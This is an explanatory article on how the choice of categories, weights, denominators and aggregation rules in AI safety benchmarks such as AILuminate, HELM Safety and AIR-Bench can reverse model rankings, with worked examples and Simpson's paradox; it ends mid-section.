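# How the choice of outcome categories changes which AI model ranks as safest

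## What goes into a ranking of models by safety?

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model does things the evaluators consider harmful, such as explaining how to make a weapon, helping to run a scam, encouraging self-harm or giving out a private person's address. Most published evaluations cover language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many evaluators rank models by their results, and people act on these rankings. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) lists among its intended readers companies choosing a model to build into a product and regulators who set standards for the industry.

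A safety ranking depends on the evaluators' choices as well as on the models. Evaluators sort results into outcome categories, which may be kinds of harm, subtasks or types of failure. The scope of an evaluation is the set of categories it includes. Two evaluators with different scopes can rank the same two models in opposite orders, even when the data contain no errors. A ranking reversal is a switch in the order of two models caused only by a change in the scope, the weights or the counting rule.

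### From prompts to a ranking

In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers, released v0.5, a trial version of its safety benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them. Vidgen and colleagues documented each step, so v0.5 is a convenient example.

The working group first drew up a list of 13 hazard categories and wrote tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. For feasibility reasons, it wrote no tests for the other six, which were privacy, specialised advice, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

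To create the prompts, experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and templates turned each fragment into several questions and statements. The resulting 43,090 prompts were spread very unevenly across categories. Hate received 27,250 because some templates were repeated for each protected group on a list, while suicide and self-harm received 1,810.

The group gave every prompt to 13 models and needed a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as unsafe. Because there were 560,170 responses to label, the group used LlamaGuard, a language model adapted for filtering unsafe text, which flagged 4.8% of them. Three human annotators then checked a sample and found that only 358 of 660 flagged responses were unsafe, as were 88 of 660 unflagged ones. Errors on that scale matter because failures were rare. The group's reference models failed on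 between 0.3% and 3.0% of prompts, depending on the category.

The labels give a failure rate for each category, the share of its prompts on which the model behaved unsafely. Evaluators then combine these rates into an overall score and rank the models by it. MLCommons did this cautiously in v0.5, converting each failure rate into a grade on a five-point scale and taking a model's worst category grade as its overall grade. Other evaluators take an average, either pooled or by category. A pooled average is the failure rate across all prompts, so categories with more prompts count for more. A category average weights every category's failure rate equally. On the v0.5 prompts, hate would carry 63% of the weight in a pooled average and one seventh in a category average.

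### Two models, four categories

Suppose that an evaluator tests two invented models with 100 prompts in each of four categories and finds these failure rates:

| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4% | 8% |
| Self-harm | 6% | 9% |
| Privacy | 20% | 5% |
| Weapons | 2% | 4% |
| **Mean of all four** | **8.0%** | **6.5%** |
| **Mean without privacy** | **4.0%** | **7.0%** |

Model B looks safer when all four categories are counted, but model A looks safer, and by a wider margin, when privacy is left out. A does better in the other three categories, but its privacy record is bad enough to outweigh its lead in all three combined (the next section gives the general condition for this). Every category has the same number of prompts, so the pooled average equals the category average, and the choice between them doesn't cause the reversal.

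Privacy is a realistic category to disagree about. MLCommons itself left it untested in v0.5 and included it in the next version.

### How far real scopes differ

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Stanford University benchmark of the same name, which combines five existing benchmarks that together address six risk categories: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Its aggregate score is the mean of the five benchmark scores, so it gives equal weight to each benchmark rather than to each risk category. Four of the five benchmarks address violence, and two address sexual content. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests, counts as much as BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about social bias.

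HELM Safety covered 24 models at launch; version 1.17.0 covers 81, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page. The benchmark's five components are unchanged in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Scores this close make it hard to tell the leading models apart.

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its risk categories from eight government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China and from 16 company policies. It groups 314 narrow categories into 45, then 16, then four. It has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per narrow category. The paper also maps three earlier benchmarks onto the 45 mid-sized categories. HarmBench, one of the five components of HELM Safety, covers 12 of the 45, and the broadest of the three covers 32. None of the three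 covers automated decision-making, such as ruling on a loan application, although regulators in all three jurisdictions mention it. The leaderboard's October 2025 release, v1.16.0, still reports results under the four top-level groups.

MLCommons has replaced v0.5 with a benchmark called AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 official prompts in each, so hate no longer has more prompts than other categories. Version 1.0 covers all the hazards that v0.5 left untested, although elections are now part of specialised advice instead of a separate category. The overall grade is now based on the percentage of unsafe responses across all categories, whereas v0.5 used the worst category grade. Evaluators can turn off sexual content or specialised advice if it is irrelevant to an application. The benchmark does not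 cover social bias, which has its own component in HELM Safety. Version 1.0 is still the safety test on the website of MLCommons, which now also offers a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get around a model's safeguards.

Some evaluators define harm differently. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models in simulated conversations on 809 metrics of how a chatbot affects its users' learning, health and relationships. They report that the rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weighting.

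### Five choices that can change the order

**The choice of categories can change which model ranks safest.** This happens with real models, as it does in the running example. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reproduces AIR-Bench scores from the October 2025 release, where a higher score means a safer model. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90. GPT-5's lead comes from one of the four top-level groups, system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81. Across the other three groups, Claude averaged 0.93 and GPT-5 averaged 0.91.

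The ranking also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the categories, because splitting a category gives its subject more weight in a category average. Suppose the evaluator of models A and B replaces fraud with three categories (investment scams, identity theft and money laundering), and each model keeps its old fraud rate on all three. The means become 6.7% for A and 7.0% for B, which puts A ahead even with privacy still included. AIR-Bench scores are also sensitive to how categories are divided. The published averages match an equal weighting of the four top-level groups, but system and operational risks contain only six of the 45 mid-sized categories, while content safety contains 17. If each group's score is weighted by its number of mid-sized categories, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both come to about 0.91.

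A ranking depends on **how much weight each category gets**. An evaluator who thinks privacy failures are half as serious as the others can keep all four categories and count privacy at half weight. Model A then averages 6.3% and model B 6.7%. Equally weighted categories can still affect the ranking unequally, because a category on which all the models score alike cannot separate them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists component scores for six models. Their scores range from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, but only from 0.92 to 1.00 on the other four components. HarmBench therefore produces most of the spread in the ranking, although it has only one fifth of the weight. Without it, GPT-5's narrow lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 becomes a tie, at least in the rounded figures.

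Benchmarks differ on which behaviours count as failures. The AILuminate rules accept medical or legal advice if it comes with a disclaimer. AIR-Bench's general scoring rule gives zero to detailed help with a risky request, even if the model adds an ethical disclaimer. The same reply could therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other. Evaluators also differ in how they treat over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. It lowers a model's score on XSTest, one of the HELM Safety components, but MLCommons did not test for it in v0.5. Scale Labs measures it on its FORTRESS leaderboard but ranks models by risk score alone, with the over-refusal score beside it in parentheses.

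The **denominator** is the number of cases the evaluator divides the number of failures by. AILuminate divides by all responses, including refusals. If a model receives 100 prompts, declines 50 and answers four of the rest unsafely, its failure rate is 4% of all prompts but 8% of the prompts it answered. Changing the denominator can therefore reverse the ranking of two models that refuse at different rates, as discussed in a section below.

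An evaluator who makes these choices in two different ways can use rank correlation to measure how closely the resulting rankings agree overall. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is little help in predicting the other. Including privacy reverses the order of models A and B, so the rankings with and without it have a rank correlation of −1, the only possible value besides 1 when two models are ranked without ties.

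Longer lists usually give less dramatic figures. Six models have scores on both of Stanford's October 2025 leaderboards, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. The two leaderboards rank them in the same order, from GPT-5 at the top to xAI's Grok-4 at the bottom, apart from one tie on HELM Safety. Leaderboards with very different scopes can agree when the gaps between models are wide. But the top model can change even when two rankings are highly correlated. Ranking the eight models in the AIR-Bench table on content safety alone gives a rank correlation of 0.95 with the overall ranking, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaces GPT-5 in first place.

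## When can adding or dropping a category reverse a ranking?

Adding, dropping or reweighting categories can reverse the order of two models only if each model has a lower failure rate than the other in at least one category. This holds whenever both models face the same cases and the aggregate score is a weighted mean of the category failure rates, with positive weights that sum to one.

### Dominance

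One model dominates another if it does at least as well in every category and better in at least one. If we subtract the other model's failure rate from the dominant model's in each category, every difference is zero or negative, and at least one is negative. The gap between the two aggregate scores is the weighted sum of these differences. The weights are positive, so the sum is negative and the dominant model has the lower overall failure rate. Dropping a category removes one term and rescales the others, which cannot make the sum positive. At worst, the models tie, if the evaluator drops every category in which the dominant model was better.

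If neither of two models dominates the other, each leads in at least one category, so each comes first under some weighting. Suppose a model leads by one point in a single category and trails by 50 points in all the others. It still comes first if that category has more than 50/51 of the weight, about 98%.

Economists use the same result for indices that rank countries. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) prove it in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for weights that may also be zero. If an option leads or ties under every weighting, it must lead or tie when a single category has all the weight. This is true for each category, so the option can't be worse than another in any of them.

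Both models must be tested on the same cases. If their mixes of prompts differ, even a dominant model can have a worse pooled average, as the next section explains.

*PerfArena* (2026) uses dominance to compare language models by the performance of the code they write. Its metrics, such as energy use and peak memory, have no common unit, and their importance depends on where the code will run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the only model undominated on both of the benchmark's problem sets, and it dominated 11 other models on one and 10 on the other. The paper treats a difference as a tie unless it is statistically significant. This keeps noise from deciding the result but weakens the guarantee, because a tie can hide a small real deficit that would matter if that metric were weighted heavily.

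Dominance rarely determines a whole ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked language models separately in each subject of a large question collection, and the median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart. An evaluator can instead publish the set of models that no other model dominates, as in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026).

### The break-even weight

Neither model in the running example dominates the other, so their order depends on the weights. Write d for model A's failure rate minus model B's in a category, and w for the category's weight. A ranks as safer when

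w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ < 0.

The differences are −4 points for fraud, −3 for self-harm, +15 for privacy and −2 for weapons. They add up to +6, so with equal weights B leads by 1.5 points.

Let privacy have weight w and let the other three categories share the rest equally. Model A averages 4% on those three and 20% on privacy, so its score is 4(1 − w) + 20w, or 4 + 16w. Model B averages 7% on the three and 5% on privacy, so its score is 7(1 − w) + 5w, or 7 − 2w. The scores are equal when w = 1/6. A looks safer below that weight and B above it. Leaving privacy out sets w to 0, which puts A ahead, while weighting all four categories equally sets w to 1/4, which puts B ahead. Counting privacy at half weight, as in the previous section, sets w to 1/7, which is just low enough to put A ahead.

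JRC's *Step 6*, a set of slides on composite indices from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends reading a weight in an average as a trade-off, meaning how much of an advantage on one indicator makes up for a disadvantage on another. Weights are easy to misread as statements of importance. Read as a trade-off, the break-even point of 0.6 means that A leads if the evaluator counts a privacy failure as less than 0.6 of a failure in any other category, and B leads if it counts as more.

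The break-even weight for privacy is 1/6 when the other three categories have equal weights. It rises to 4/19 (21%) if all the remaining weight goes to fraud, where A has its biggest lead, and falls to 2/17 (12%) if it all goes to weapons. So however the evaluator divides the remaining weight, B leads when privacy has more than 21% of the total, and A leads when privacy has less than 12%.

The same reasoning gives a general test for adding a category. If one model leads by D points on the current categories and trails by G points in a new one, adding the new category reverses the order when its weight is greater than D/(D + G). In the example, A leads by 3 points without privacy and trails by 15 on privacy, so the threshold is 3/18, or 1/6 again.

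When a category is added to n others in a category average, it gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), so it reverses the order only if G, the leader's deficit in the new category, is more than n times D, its existing lead. A's deficit on privacy was 15 points, more than the 9 it had to exceed. With 12 categories, as in AILuminate, a model with a one-point lead stays ahead if it trails by less than 12 points in a thirteenth category. A model with a lead of a tenth of a point falls behind if it trails by more than 1.2 points. Longer lists make clear leads harder to reverse, but many leading models now score too close together for this to keep their order stable.

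A model can lose its lead when a category is dropped only if its margin over the other model is larger in that category than on average. For model B, that category can only be privacy, where it leads by 15 points. It trails by a combined 9 points in the other three categories. With equal weights, B therefore leads under all eight scopes that include privacy, and A leads under the other seven.

The size of the privacy gap may depend on the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that five safety benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud but not on privacy.

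### Splitting and merging categories

Splitting a category gives its subject more weight in a category average, as it did for fraud in the previous section, and the evaluator may not notice. Suppose the evaluator instead splits privacy into two categories, such as leaked addresses and leaked medical records, and each model keeps its old privacy rate in both. Privacy now counts twice, so its weight rises from 1/4 to 2/5, and B's lead grows from 1.5 points to 4.2.

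Merging categories has the opposite effect, and the result depends on which ones are merged. In the table, a merged category's failure rate is assumed to be the average of its two parts' rates.

| Categories | Weight of privacy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1/4 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Privacy split in two | 2/5 | 10.4% | 6.2% |
| Privacy merged with fraud | 1/6 | 6.7% | 6.5% |
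| Privacy merged with self-harm | 1/6 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Privacy merged with weapons | 1/6 | 7.0% | 7.2% |

All three mergers reduce privacy to the same weight, but B leads after the first, the models tie after the second, and A leads after the third. Each merger also cuts the weight of the category merged with privacy from 1/4 to 1/6. A does best when privacy is merged with weapons because A's lead is smallest on weapons, so A loses least when that category counts for less.

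The same thing happens when an index combines whole benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that places AI systems and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability and difficulty. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the answers to individual questions stay the same. They suggest fitting the model to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks lack published results for each question.

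A pooled average avoids this problem because relabelling prompts does not change the total number of failures. But each category's weight then depends on how many prompts it has. If the evaluator keeps 100 prompts in each of the other three categories and the failure rates stay the same, A and B have equal pooled averages with 60 privacy prompts. A looks safer with 50 privacy prompts, and B looks safer with 70. The number of prompts in a category often depends on how easy they are to write rather than how much the harm matters, as with the hate category in MLCommons' v0.5.

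Small categories make category averages noisy. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception in AI models, divides its items into 21 groups of very different sizes. If the groups are weighted equally, solving one more item raises a model's overall average by about half a point when the item is in a group of 10, but by only about a hundredth of a point when it is in the largest group, which has 484. A few answers in the smallest groups can therefore reverse a close ranking.

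The two averages often produce mostly the same ranking. *GENEB* (2026) compared them for 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The histone modifications category contains 30 of the tasks, so it has 30% of the weight in a pooled average but under 8% in a category average. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.988 and the same top five models, although two of the five swapped places. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models, reports both averages and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the individual data sources. Comparing the averages is easy, but it would not reveal the reversal between A and B, because their categories are all the same size and the two averages are therefore identical.

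### The splitting bias in decision analysis

Decision analysts have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. They help people choose between options such as flood defences or power plants by listing objectives, asking people to weight them and adding up the weighted scores. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives and described them with three, four, five or six attributes. Participants gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail, and this happened with every weighting technique the researchers used. The researchers thought this was because attributes come to mind more easily when someone spells them out.

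This tendency is called the splitting bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) model it as people starting from equal weights and adjusting them too little towards what they really think. A simple average across categories is the extreme case, because the evaluator doesn't adjust the equal weights at all.

Warning people about the bias does not reliably remove it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training on local residents and students who were evaluating options for regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, list that study among those where the bias appeared despite instructions to avoid it. All five splitting experiments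 in their review found differences between split and unsplit weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn against overinterpreting group results, because averaging weights over many people makes them more equal, and the averages may not describe any individual.

One remedy is to weight the broad groups first and then divide each group's weight among its subcategories, so that splitting a subcategory leaves the group's total unchanged. But this can produce the opposite distortion, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias. They examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, almost all of which used weighting by groups. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights they could compare, objectives in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. People had not given large groups enough extra weight to make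 up for the number of objectives inside them.

AIR-Bench has the same feature, because its equally weighted top-level groups differ in size. A mid-sized category carries about 4.2% of the total weight on average in the group with six such categories, but 1.5% in the group with 17. These weights are reasonable if the evaluators consider the broad groups equally important. However, evaluators cannot weight both the groups and the categories equally unless every group has the same number of categories.

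### Other ways to combine categories

A weighted mean is only one possible rule, and in the running example the choice of rule changes which model wins. Model A has the lower failure rate in three of the four categories, so it wins if the evaluator counts category wins. Model B has the lower mean. B also wins under a worst-category rule, which ranks each model by its highest failure rate, because B's highest is 9% for self-harm and A's is 20% for privacy. Counting wins is a simple form of voting, and a later section considers whether any voting rule is fair.

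The ranking under the worst-category rule can also reverse when the scope changes. Without privacy, A's highest failure rate is 6% and B's is 9%, so A moves ahead. Splitting a category can change the ranking under this rule only if the parts have different failure rates. Suppose privacy is included and all eight of B's fraud failures occurred on 25 prompts about investment scams. If the evaluator makes those prompts a separate category, B's worst failure rate rises to 32%. A failed only four fraud prompts in total, so its rate in the new category cannot exceed 16%. A's worst rate is still its 20% in privacy, so A now ranks as safer.

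Some rules fall between a mean and a worst-category rule. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which AI agents try to make software run faster. The benchmark combines results with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores, so a score near zero has a very large effect. For each agent, the 10 worst tasks contributed between 58.5% and 82.8% of that sum. The paper accepts that penalising severe slowdowns is reasonable, but notes that a difference in rank may reflect a few near-total failures rather than general performance. Evaluators can also make certain failures count for more by giving them severity weights, which a later section covers.

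Rescaling can change the order too. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns that a ranking based on a weighted average depends on the scoring scales even when the weights stay the same. For example, many indices rescale every category so that the best result becomes 0 and the worst becomes 100. With only two models, A would then score 0 in three categories and 100 in privacy, for a mean of 25, and B would have a mean of 75. These means reflect only how many categories each model wins, because the rescaling discards the size of every gap.

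The choice of rule matters most for models with uneven results. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compared an ordinary mean with 16 other methods on ten fictitious countries. Thirteen of the methods produced rankings that had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the mean's ranking, and most of the changes in rank affected countries that did well on some indicators and badly on others. Model A is uneven in this way because it has one very poor category.

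### The share of weightings that support an order

When the weights are disputable, an evaluator can report how much the ranking depends on them. The simplest measure is the share of possible weightings under which one model leads. To estimate it, the evaluator draws many random sets of weights, ranks the models under each and counts how often each model leads. For a pair of options, decision analysts call this kind of measure a pairwise winning index. Tervonen's *SMAA pair-wise winning indices* defines it as the share of samples in which one option ranks above the other.

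For models A and B, the share of weightings under which each one leads can be calculated exactly. If only privacy and fraud have weight, B leads until fraud has 15/19 of the total. The limit is 15/18 if self-harm replaces fraud, and 15/17 if weapons does. These three limits mark off the corner of the space of possible weightings where B leads. The corner's share of the space is the product of the three fractions, so B leads under 58% of weightings and A under 42%. A reader who saw only the means, 6.5% for B and 8.0% for A, would probably expect B to lead under more of them.

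Many of these weightings are unreasonable because they give almost all the weight to one category. *Rank-optimal weighting* (2016) searched for the weights that give each country its best possible rank in the OECD's Better Life Index, and some countries reached theirs with all the weight on a single dimension. The paper suggests setting a minimum weight to prevent this. If every category in the running example must have at least 10% of the weight, A's share falls from 42% to 30%. Seth and McGillivray use similar limits to test whether countries' gains on the United Nations' Human Development Index are real, assuming that people can agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each component.

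The Human Development Index combines health, education and standard of living, and for many years it was their equally weighted mean. Foster and colleagues tested its 2004 ranking of 177 countries and found that 69.7% of pairs keep their order under every possible weighting, because one country does at least as well as the other on all three components. Among the top ten countries, however, only four of the 45 pairs had a fixed order.

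For the remaining pairs, instead of the share of weightings, they measure the largest part of the total weight that a critic could reassign freely without reversing the order. This is the leader's margin under the original weights divided by the sum of that margin and the rival's largest advantage in any one component. Model B leads by 1.5 points and A's largest advantage is 4 points, on fraud, so the measure is 1.5/5.5, or 27%. The size of a lead is a poor guide to how well it would survive a change of weights. Ireland led Canada and Australia led Sweden by the same 0.006 on the index, but the measure was 14% for Ireland, because Canada did better on health, and 100% for Australia, which was ahead on everything.

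Rankings are more stable when the components tend to rise and fall together. Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the number of secure comparisons to the statistical association between components, using the Human Development Index and indices of economic freedom and environmental performance. A safety benchmark should therefore produce more stable rankings if models that do well on fraud also do well on privacy. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) drew random weights for the Global AI Index, which ranks countries by AI development, and found that most countries were unlikely to keep their published positions.

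Requiring every position to stay the same is too strict a test of stability for long rankings. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, ranked 30 universities on eight attributes and then drew two million random sets of weights. Only ten draws reproduced the full ranking, but in 98% of all draws, at least four of the original top five stayed in the top five. They propose giving partial credit to similar rankings and letting the user decide which changes matter. Someone choosing the safest model for a product could count only changes in first place.

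Chen and Jagadish also caution that a stable ranking may not be the right one for a given purpose. The share of weightings depends on how the evaluator draws the weights and which categories are listed. For example, splitting privacy into two equal subcategories gives it more weight in a typical random draw, which lowers A's share from 42% to 13%.

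## When is a reversal a true Simpson's paradox?

Models A and B switch ranks because each does better than the other in at least one category. In a true Simpson's paradox, one model has the lower failure rate in every category but the higher rate when all the cases are pooled. This can happen only if the two models faced different mixes of cases. Most safety benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so a reversal in their rankings is rarely a Simpson's paradox. Researchers sometimes use the name more loosely, for any total that shows a different pattern from the categories within it.

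### The strict definition

Edward Simpson described the paradox in 1951, about half a century after Karl Pearson and Udny Yule noticed similar effects. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, list the possible results of comparing two options in two groups and then in the pooled data. Each of the three comparisons can favour either option or neither, which makes 27 combinations. Only four count as the paradox. In all four, the same option leads in both groups, but in two it trails in the pooled data and in the other two it only ties, which they call the weak paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses a looser definition that allows ties within groups, but it also excludes cases where the groups favour different options.

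The running example fails this test, because neither A nor B leads in every category.

Simpson's paradox cannot occur when both models are tested on the same mix of categories. A model's pooled failure rate is the average of its category rates, weighted by each category's share of that model's cases. If those shares are the same for both models, a model with a lower failure rate in every category must also have a lower pooled rate. For the paradox to occur, some categories must be harder than others, and one model must have been tested on a larger share of hard cases.

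### The kidney-stone study

A well-known medical case comes from a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a keyhole operation. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, reproduce the numbers of successful operations:

| Patients | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
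| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| **All patients** | **273 of 350 (78%)** | **289 of 350 (83%)** |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower rate overall. Its overall rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients.

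### A safety example

Suppose that an evaluator sorts prompts into easy ones, which ask for something harmful outright, and hard ones, which disguise the request. Two invented models, C and D, each receive 1,000 prompts, but C receives mostly hard ones and D mostly easy ones. They fail as follows:

| Prompts | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Hard | 90 of 900 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
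| **All prompts** | **91 of 1,000 (9.1%)** | **33 of 1,000 (3.3%)** |

C is safer on both kinds of prompt, yet its pooled failure rate is almost three times D's.

The mixes need not differ this much for the ranking to reverse. If 10% of D's prompts are hard, C falls behind as soon as more than 26% of its own prompts are hard. But for some pairs of models, no mix can reverse the ranking. A model's pooled rate always lies between its lowest and highest category rates, so C's must be between 1% and 10% and D's between 2% and 15%. A reversal is possible here because these ranges overlap. If C failed on fewer than 2% of the hard prompts, the ranges would not overlap, and C would rank ahead of D under any mix.

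The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the probability of the paradox in random data at no more than 3%. But if evaluators save their hardest tests for the models they expect to do well, the assignment of prompts is not random and would produce the pattern in the table.

### Direct standardisation

To correct for unequal mixes, the evaluator chooses one standard mix and works out what each model's overall rate would be if it had faced that mix. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. If s is a category's share of the standard mix and r is the model's failure rate in that category, then

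standardised rate = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ.

With equal shares of easy and hard prompts, C's rate is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. D's is half of 2% plus half of 15%, or 8.5%. Other standard mixes give other figures:

| Share of hard prompts | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (D's own mix) | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 90% (C's own mix) | 9.1% | 13.7% |

C ranks ahead of D whichever standard mix is used because it leads in every category, but the size of its lead depends on the mix. If each model led in one category, the choice of mix would determine how much each category counts, and could change which model ranks first.

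*Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same correction to the kidney-stone data and finds open surgery better overall. Of the 700 patients in the two groups, 49% had large stones. If each treatment group had that mix, open surgery would succeed in 83% of cases and keyhole surgery in 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals.

The correction reduces precision because it can give a lot of weight to a small group. Half the weight in D's standardised rate comes from only 100 hard prompts, and half the weight in C's comes from 100 easy prompts with a single failure. The standardised gap of 3 points has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so these data could not rule out a tie. If C failed one more easy prompt, the two models would be level in that group and the strict paradox would disappear. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that, as data accumulate, the paradox can appear, vanish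 and return in the opposite direction without end. Standardisation is also impossible if a model was never tested on one of the categories, because it has no rate there to reweight.

### How models come to face different mixes

A fixed benchmark protects against the paradox as long as every model completes it and the evaluator counts every response. That protection can fail in at least four ways.

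Incident rates are the most obvious place to find a true Simpson's paradox, because models in everyday use have different users. A model sold to computer-security firms will receive a larger share of risky requests than one built into a homework app, so it could cause more incidents per million conversations even if it handles every type of request more safely. Nickerson and Brown mention a similar case, in which America West had a higher share of on-time flights overall than Alaska Airlines, although Alaska did better in each of the five cities compared. This is possible only because the airlines divided their flights differently among the cities.

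In an adaptive test, a tester trying to break a model's safeguards may start with a simple request and move on to more elaborate ones only if the model refuses. The more resistant model then faces more of the hard attempts, which count against it in a pooled rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with drug doses. Doctors give higher doses to patients who respond poorly, so higher doses can appear to go with weaker effects.

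Runs can also end early. If one model reaches a time or cost limit before finishing the long, difficult tasks, its failure rate covers an easier set of tasks than its rival's. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes how dropouts distorted a study of Stack Exchange, a website where people answer each other's questions. Askers accepted answers written later in a session more often than earlier ones, as if people improved with practice. But among sessions of the same length, acceptance fell with each successive answer. People who wrote many answers in one sitting wrote better ones from the start, and only they remained in the data by the end of a long session.

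Finally, an evaluator may give both models the same prompts but calculate each model's failure rate only over the prompts it answered. Suppose C and D each receive 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard prompts, and their failure rates on answered prompts stay as before. C answers everything and fails 110 times, a rate of 5.5%. D answers all the easy prompts but only 100 of the hard ones, and fails 35 times in 1,100 answers, a rate of 3.2%. D has the lower overall rate despite doing worse on both kinds of prompt, because its refusals removed most of the hard prompts from its total.

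### Real cases in machine learning

No one appears to have published a clear case of the strict paradox in an AI safety evaluation. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* includes five invented medical datasets that test whether language models can recognise the paradox. Two other papers use Simpson's name for their own results, but neither result meets the strict definition.

The older paper, *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), compares two ways of scoring a language system on many samples: score each sample and average the scores, or pool the samples and calculate one score. The results can differ for precision, the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. If a filter flags one passage in one document, correctly, and nine in another, three of them correctly, its precision is 100% in the first and 33% in the second. The average is 67%, but pooled precision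 is 40%, because only four of the ten flags are correct. The two methods always agree if every sample has the same denominator. They therefore agree on accuracy, where each sample counts as one case, and on a failure rate over a fixed list of prompts. They can differ on a failure rate over answered prompts, because the model's refusals change the denominator.

Yuan and colleagues examined a problem in training, where developers often train a system to improve the average score per sample but judge the result by the pooled score. The two scores moved in opposite directions in 59 of 115 training steps in a test on recognising paraphrases, and at 77 of 195 sampled points in machine translation. These conflicts are real, but the counts do not show that one version of a model was better on every sample and worse in the pool, because an average can improve while many samples get worse. *Finding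 Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) lists a looser variant of the paradox that fits better, averaged association reversal, in which the pooled result differs from the average of the groups' results. Yuan and colleagues claim only a connection to the paradox and coin a separate term, Simpson's bias.

The more recent paper, *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, is about side effects of reducing bias. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to questions from BBQ, the social-bias test that is also part of HELM Safety. They then measured the models' accuracy on questions about other traits, such as age, religion and physical appearance. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other half contain enough information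 to identify the right person.

Overall accuracy rose for every trait in every model. But when the researchers separated the two kinds of question, they found that accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance had fallen in all three models:

| Questions on physical appearance | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
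| Enough information | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 66.9% → 75.6% |
| **All** | **68.7% → 75.1%** | **62.8% → 65.7%** | **77.5% → 80.7%** |

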